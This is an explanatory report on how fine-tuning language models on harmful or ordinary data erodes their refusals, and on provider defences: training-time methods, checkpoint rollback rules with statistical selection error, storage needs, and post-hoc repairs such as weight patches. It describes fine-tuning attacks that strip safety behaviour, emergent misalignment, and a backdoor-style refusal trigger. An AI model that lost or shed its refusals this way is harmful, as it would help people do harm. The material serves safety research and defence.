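In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples, about 7,500 school mathematics problems, or more than 60,000 questions paired with database queries. With batches of 64, an epoch took two steps on the harmful examples, 117 on the mathematics problems and roughly 1,000 on the database queries.

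In the table, ASR is the share of Qi and colleagues' harmful requests for which a classifier labelled the model's answer harmful. The mathematics score is the share of test problems the model solved. The code score measures how many words the model's query shares with a reference query, not whether the query works.

| Training data | Model | Task score, original → epoch 5 | ASR, original | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 20 |
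|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Llama | – | 1.5% | 95.5% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Harmful | Mistral | – | 23.6% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful | Qwen | – | 12.1% | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics | Llama | 76.7% → 84.9% | 1.5% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Mathematics | Mistral | 28.5% → 51.5% | 23.6% | 29.4% | 34.5% | 42.0% |
| Mathematics | Qwen | 70.6% → 80.9% | 12.1% | 14.5% | 19.3% | 31.6% |
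| Code | Llama | 26.4% → 98.3% | 1.5% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 45.0% |
| Code | Mistral | 12.8% → 85.6% | 23.6% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 62.4% |
| Code | Qwen | 78.3% → 99.3% | 12.1% | 27.0% | 39.4% | 52.8% |

When fine-tuned on harmful data, Llama had lost nearly all its refusals by epoch 5, which was only step 10. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 68.5 to 68.1 per cent.

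On ordinary data, ASR was higher at each successive test in all six jobs, with no recovery like the one Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw. It is unclear whether the figures for epochs 5, 10 and 20 come from one long run or from separate runs of different lengths.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues tabulate task scores only up to epoch 5, but they report that scores kept rising afterwards. Because the code score can't exceed 100 per cent, rolling Llama back from epoch 20 to epoch 5 would lower its score by at most 1.7 points, and would cut its ASR from 45.0 to 28.5 per cent. The same rollback would lower Qwen's score by at most 0.7 points and cut its ASR from 52.8 to 27.0 per cent. Mistral could lose up to 14.4 points.

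### How far existing defences delayed the rise

Zhang, Ma and colleagues also tested four methods that use safety examples during training. SafeTune mixes them into the customer's file, and Lisa alternates between training on them and training on the customer's data. BackdoorAlign attaches a secret phrase to the safety examples, which the provider later adds to users' prompts to trigger refusals. DeepAlign teaches the model to refuse even after the first few words of a harmful answer. The table shows Llama's ASR.

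| Method | Harmful, epoch 5 | Harmful, epoch 10 | Harmful, epoch 20 | Mathematics, epoch 20 | Code, epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 95.5% | 97.6% | 100% | 14.5% | 45.0% |
| SafeTune | 25.4% | 36.3% | 64.7% | 13.5% | 38.5% |
| Lisa | 12.0% | 26.5% | 55.8% | 11.9% | 32.4% |
| BackdoorAlign | 10.0% | 15.4% | 46.3% | 9.0% | 28.9% |
| DeepAlign | 4.6% | 10.8% | 26.4% | 7.3% | 25.0% |

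None of the four stopped the rise in ASR. DeepAlign slowed it most: Llama's ASR after 20 epochs on mathematics or code was slightly lower than after five epochs of plain fine-tuning. Qwen on mathematics took only about twice as long to reach the same ASR. A delay still helps a provider that keeps checkpoints, because more of them will be safe to return to. For example, the DeepAlign model trained on harmful data had an ASR below 5 per cent at epoch 5.

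The researchers' own method removes the part of each update that conflicts with refusing. After five epochs on harmful data, Llama's attack success rate was 1.9 per cent, and they report that it stayed near zero in longer training. On a mixture of mathematics and harmful data, the method took 28 per cent more GPU time than plain fine-tuning.

### A rule for choosing the checkpoint

Suppose a provider always serves the latest checkpoint whose ASR is below a fixed limit, and treats the original model as checkpoint zero. The table applies this rule to the plain fine-tuning results. Scores marked "or more" are based on the assumption that accuracy didn't fall after epoch 5.

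| Job | Limit of 10% | Task score | Limit of 30% | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, harmful | Original | – | Original | – |
| Llama, mathematics | Epoch 10 | 84.9% or more | Epoch 20 | 84.9% or more |
| Llama, code | Original | 26.4% | Epoch 5 | 98.3% |
| Mistral, harmful | None | – | Original | – |
| Mistral, mathematics | None | – | Epoch 5 | 51.5% |
| Mistral, code | None | – | Original | 12.8% |
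| Qwen, harmful | None | – | Original | – |
| Qwen, mathematics | None | – | Epoch 10 | 80.9% or more |
| Qwen, code | None | – | Epoch 5 | 99.3% |

For the Llama code job, the customer loses the entire gain of 71.9 points under the stricter limit. Under the looser one, the customer loses at most 1.7 points, but the limit allows a model that answers 28.5 per cent of harmful requests. When Llama is trained on harmful data, no fine-tuned checkpoint meets either limit. Serving the original model then amounts to rejecting the job, which is reasonable when the file has no legitimate purpose.

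A fixed limit makes little sense for Mistral and Qwen, whose original models already have an ASR above 10 per cent. A provider could instead let ASR rise at most 10 percentage points above the original model's. All three mathematics jobs would then keep a fine-tuned checkpoint, and all three code jobs would return to the original model.

Small differences in measurement can decide the result. Zhang, Ma and colleagues give Qwen's ASR after five epochs of code as 27.0 per cent in one table and 21.8 in another, and only the lower figure meets the relative limit. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author, gives Llama's ASR on code as 18.5 per cent instead of 28.5, although most of the comparable figures in the two papers match. One of the two figures may be a misprint. Under a limit of 20 per cent, the difference between them would decide whether the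 customer kept nearly all of the gain on the task or none of it.

The gap between tests also matters. The code models trained for about 5,000 steps before epoch 5, and a checkpoint from that period might have had most of the task score and a much lower ASR. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints every few steps, which let them find safe ones that had already learned most of an insecure-code task.

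Saving more checkpoints doesn't help when the model learns the task and the harmful behaviour together. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all of them became misaligned. No checkpoint was aligned and still had 90 per cent of the task performance, probably because much of the alignment test measured the task itself, giving dangerous medical advice.

The choice of safety measure can also change which checkpoint qualifies. In two of the insecure-code runs, the models' answers became less truthful almost immediately, and the last checkpoints before this decline had learned only 5.9 and 0.0 per cent of the task.

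### Checkpoints that look safe by chance

Comparing many checkpoints creates a selection error, because the one that looks safest may have scored well by chance. Suppose a provider tests twenty checkpoints with 100 requests each, and the true rate of harmful answers is 10 per cent for all of them. The lowest count will be about five on average, so that checkpoint will appear to give harmful answers about half as often as it does.

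If an unsafe checkpoint has a chance f of passing one test, the chance that at least one of n passes is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With the earlier threshold of six harmful answers, f is 0.058, so the chance that at least one of the twenty passes is about 69 per cent. A provider that works back from the end of the job through ten such checkpoints has a 45 per cent chance of wrongly accepting one before it reaches a safe one.

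If the provider retests each checkpoint that passes, using new requests as it would to confirm an alarm, the chance of wrongly accepting one of those ten falls to about 3 per cent. These figures assume the tests are independent.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports that selecting a checkpoint using validation data led to only a small error for a classifier that detects unsafe text. Across six tasks, the selected checkpoint's test F1 was at most 0.019 below that of the checkpoint that did best on the test data. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. A provider that tests a chat model with only 100 requests per checkpoint would probably see a larger error.

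The wording of the rule also affects which checkpoint is selected. Schreiber and Goldstein chose the latest checkpoint with no statistically significant loss of alignment. Using fewer test prompts would tend to select a later and possibly less safe checkpoint, because fewer losses would be significant.

A provider can avoid this by requiring the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval to be below the limit. If each test used all 330 of Qi and colleagues' requests, the upper ends for Llama on mathematics would be about 11 per cent at epoch 5 and 13 per cent at epoch 10. Both checkpoints would exceed the 10 per cent limit, so the customer would go back to the original model and lose 8.2 points. A larger test might narrow the interval enough for the epoch 5 checkpoint to pass.

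### What a provider has to save

To serve a checkpoint, a provider needs its trained weights and the text format used in training. If the job used LoRA, it also needs the exact original model. To resume training as if it had never stopped, it needs several more things:

- The optimizer's state. AdamW, which Zhang, Ma and colleagues used, keeps two running averages for every trained weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and uses them to set the size of each update.
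- The position in the learning-rate schedule.
- The shuffled order of the examples and the position within it. Otherwise the model may train on some examples twice in an epoch and miss others.
- The state of the random-number generator, if training uses randomness in other ways.

If the bicycle shop's job resumed from step 100 without restoring its place in the data, it might repeat some of the 400 examples it had already used in that epoch.

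The table gives estimated storage for an 8-billion-parameter model, based on two bytes per weight for serving. Resuming training takes another 12 bytes per trained weight, for a more precise copy of the weight and the two averages. The LoRA column is for rank 16 on every weight matrix in Llama-3.1-8B's layers, or about 42 million trained weights.

| | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint, to serve | 84 MB | 16 GB |
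| One checkpoint, to resume | 590 MB | 112 GB |
| Twenty checkpoints, to serve | 1.7 GB | 320 GB |
| Twenty checkpoints, to resume | 12 GB | 2.2 TB |

Storage is therefore a weak reason to keep only three checkpoints for a LoRA job, as OpenAI does. When a job trains all the weights, a provider could keep the weights from every checkpoint but save the full training state only for the latest checkpoint that passed its safety test.

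### Why resuming on the same data is likely to fail again

If a provider restores the full training state and continues with the same data, the job will make almost exactly the same updates as before. Changing the order of the examples would alter individual updates, but the model would still learn from the same examples.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues measured gradients during training on mathematics and code. The gradient for the customer's task mostly pointed away from the gradient for refusing harmful requests, although the angle varied from step to step. On average, learning the task made refusals less likely, and resuming the same training after a rollback would probably have the same effect.

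Indirect evidence suggests that even a changed run can eventually fail. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that stops training from strengthening a few internal features linked to emergent misalignment. The method reduced misalignment by up to 95 per cent, but misalignment returned under prolonged fine-tuning, possibly through other features or layers. These runs did not start from a rollback, but they suggest that a provider should keep testing a job after changing it.

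Before resuming, a provider could remove suspicious examples, add safety data, use a penalty like Goel and colleagues', or lower the learning rate. Schreiber and Goldstein retrained GPT-4o on insecure code at 3 per cent of the default rate. The new model kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance and had 76.5 per cent less misalignment. They write that they chose this approach because OpenAI's service gives no access to checkpoints. OpenAI does save a checkpoint after each epoch, but a one-epoch job like their open-model runs would produce only the final one.

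A rollback gains little if the loss of safety is temporary. Resuming from the earlier checkpoint would take the model through the same unsafe period again, whereas letting the job continue might bring it to the recovery sooner. The provider usually can't know in advance whether safety will recover, so it could save the last safe checkpoint and let the job run a little longer before deciding.

### Repairing the final model instead

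A repair changes the finished model so that it refuses harmful requests again. Zhang, Ma and colleagues compared three repairs on a Llama model trained for five epochs on mathematics and harmful data. Antidote removes weights associated with harmful answers. DirectionAlign, a kind of partial rollback, resets some weights to their original values. EnchTable adds a weight change that transfers safety behaviour from another model.

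| Option | ASR | Mathematics score | Extra GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the final model | 97.4% | 84.9% | 0 |
| Return to the original model | 1.5% | 76.7% | 0 |
| Antidote | 15.3% | 81.0% | 0.04 |
| DirectionAlign | 7.5% | 83.4% | 1.33 |
| EnchTable | 5.4% | 84.0% | 0.91 |

Repairing the fine-tuned model with EnchTable kept nearly 90 per cent of its gain in mathematics, while returning to the original model would have lost the whole gain. But the repaired model still answered more harmful requests than the original did. DirectionAlign took slightly more GPU time than training, which took 1.26 hours.

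Zhang, He and colleagues report an even better result from training on a single example, a refusal of a request to bypass security checks. After a similar mixed job, ten epochs on this example reduced Llama's ASR from 93.6 to 0.0 per cent and left its mathematics score at 84.7 per cent. The repair took about a minute of GPU time on Llama-2-7B. After purely harmful training, the same method left Mistral with an ASR of 16.4 per cent and Qwen with 10.0 per cent, both slightly below those of the original models.

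The repaired models did well on ordinary tasks, so they had not started to refuse everything. But the tests Zhang, He and colleagues list include no harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, so those tests could miss milder over-refusal.

Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning often suppresses refusals without erasing what the model learned in safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that 50 safety examples were enough to restore refusals after training on 5,000 ordinary ones. Adding a fixed prefix, without changing the weights, cut the attack success rate from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in one experiment, but only from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in another.

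### The Safety Direction Adapter

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested a repair that needs no further training. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the original model and subtract the average hidden states to find a direction v that is stronger for harmful prompts. They then change each selected weight matrix W in the fine-tuned model:

ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

This increases the matrix's output along v by a fraction λ. With λ at 0.2, an output of 5 along v becomes 6. If fine-tuning has reduced the output along v to zero, the patch has no effect.

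A provider can calculate the patch once for each original model, apply it to every model tuned from that original, and remove it if it causes problems. Finding the direction took one to two minutes on a single GPU for models of 1 to 2 billion parameters.

Han and Takahashi applied the patch to publicly available models whose training they had not controlled. The table gives average scores out of 100 for the main version of the patch. Higher scores are always better, and a high score for harmless requests means few unnecessary refusals.

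| Original model, and number of tuned models | Stage | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8) | Original | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| | Tuned | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| | Patched | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4) | Original | 64.0 | 62.3 | 46.4 | 31.2 |
| | Tuned | 64.7 | 60.1 | 26.3 | 22.0 |
| | Patched | 68.2 | 69.0 | 24.4 | 22.6 |
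| Llama-3.1-8B (4) | Original | 64.6 | 74.9 | 35.1 | 36.5 |
| | Tuned | 66.0 | 66.6 | 31.3 | 23.1 |
| | Patched | 67.2 | 70.5 | 26.9 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4) | Original | 55.0 | 66.5 | 44.6 | 51.4 |
| | Tuned | 52.7 | 66.6 | 41.1 | 43.0 |
| | Patched | 58.3 | 69.6 | 33.5 | 40.5 |

The patch improved both safety scores in all four groups, but the models also refused more harmless requests. This effect was largest at 27 billion parameters, where the score for harmless requests fell by 7.6 points. The small Qwen models' main problem before the patch was that they refused too much, and the patch made this slightly worse. The patch also recovered little or none of the lost general ability, whereas returning to the original model would have restored all of it.

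The averages don't show that three of the eight Llama-3.2-1B derivatives did worse after the patch, losing 1.1 to 2.0 points on their mean over the four scores. When the researchers recalculated the direction for one of them using Alpaca instructions as the harmless prompts, its 1.8-point loss became a 0.5-point gain, so the choice of harmless prompts can determine whether the patch helps.

The smaller gains are uncertain because the three judge models all agreed on only 22.4 per cent of about 276,000 answers. In some groups, using one judge alone reversed the apparent effect on safety. The test prompts also came from the same collections as those used to find the direction, so the patch might do less well on unfamiliar requests. Han and Takahashi didn't measure how well each model still performed the task it was tuned for, so a provider would need to check that separately.

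A provider can also leave the model unchanged and add a separate safeguard. *HyperSafe* (2026) describes a small network, generated for each fine-tuned checkpoint, that refuses harmful prompts and lets the model answer the rest. The network cut harmful response rates from 19–31 per cent to below 1 per cent and kept task accuracy within 1 per cent of the fine-tuned model's on average.

If an honest customer's model has learned a useful task, the provider could first try to repair it, then test its safety and its performance on the task, and return to the last safe checkpoint if the repair fails. If the model had already learned most of the task by that checkpoint, rolling back is simpler and avoids the side effects of a repair. When the training file is openly harmful, there is little worth preserving, and returning to the original model does not hurt any legitimate customer.
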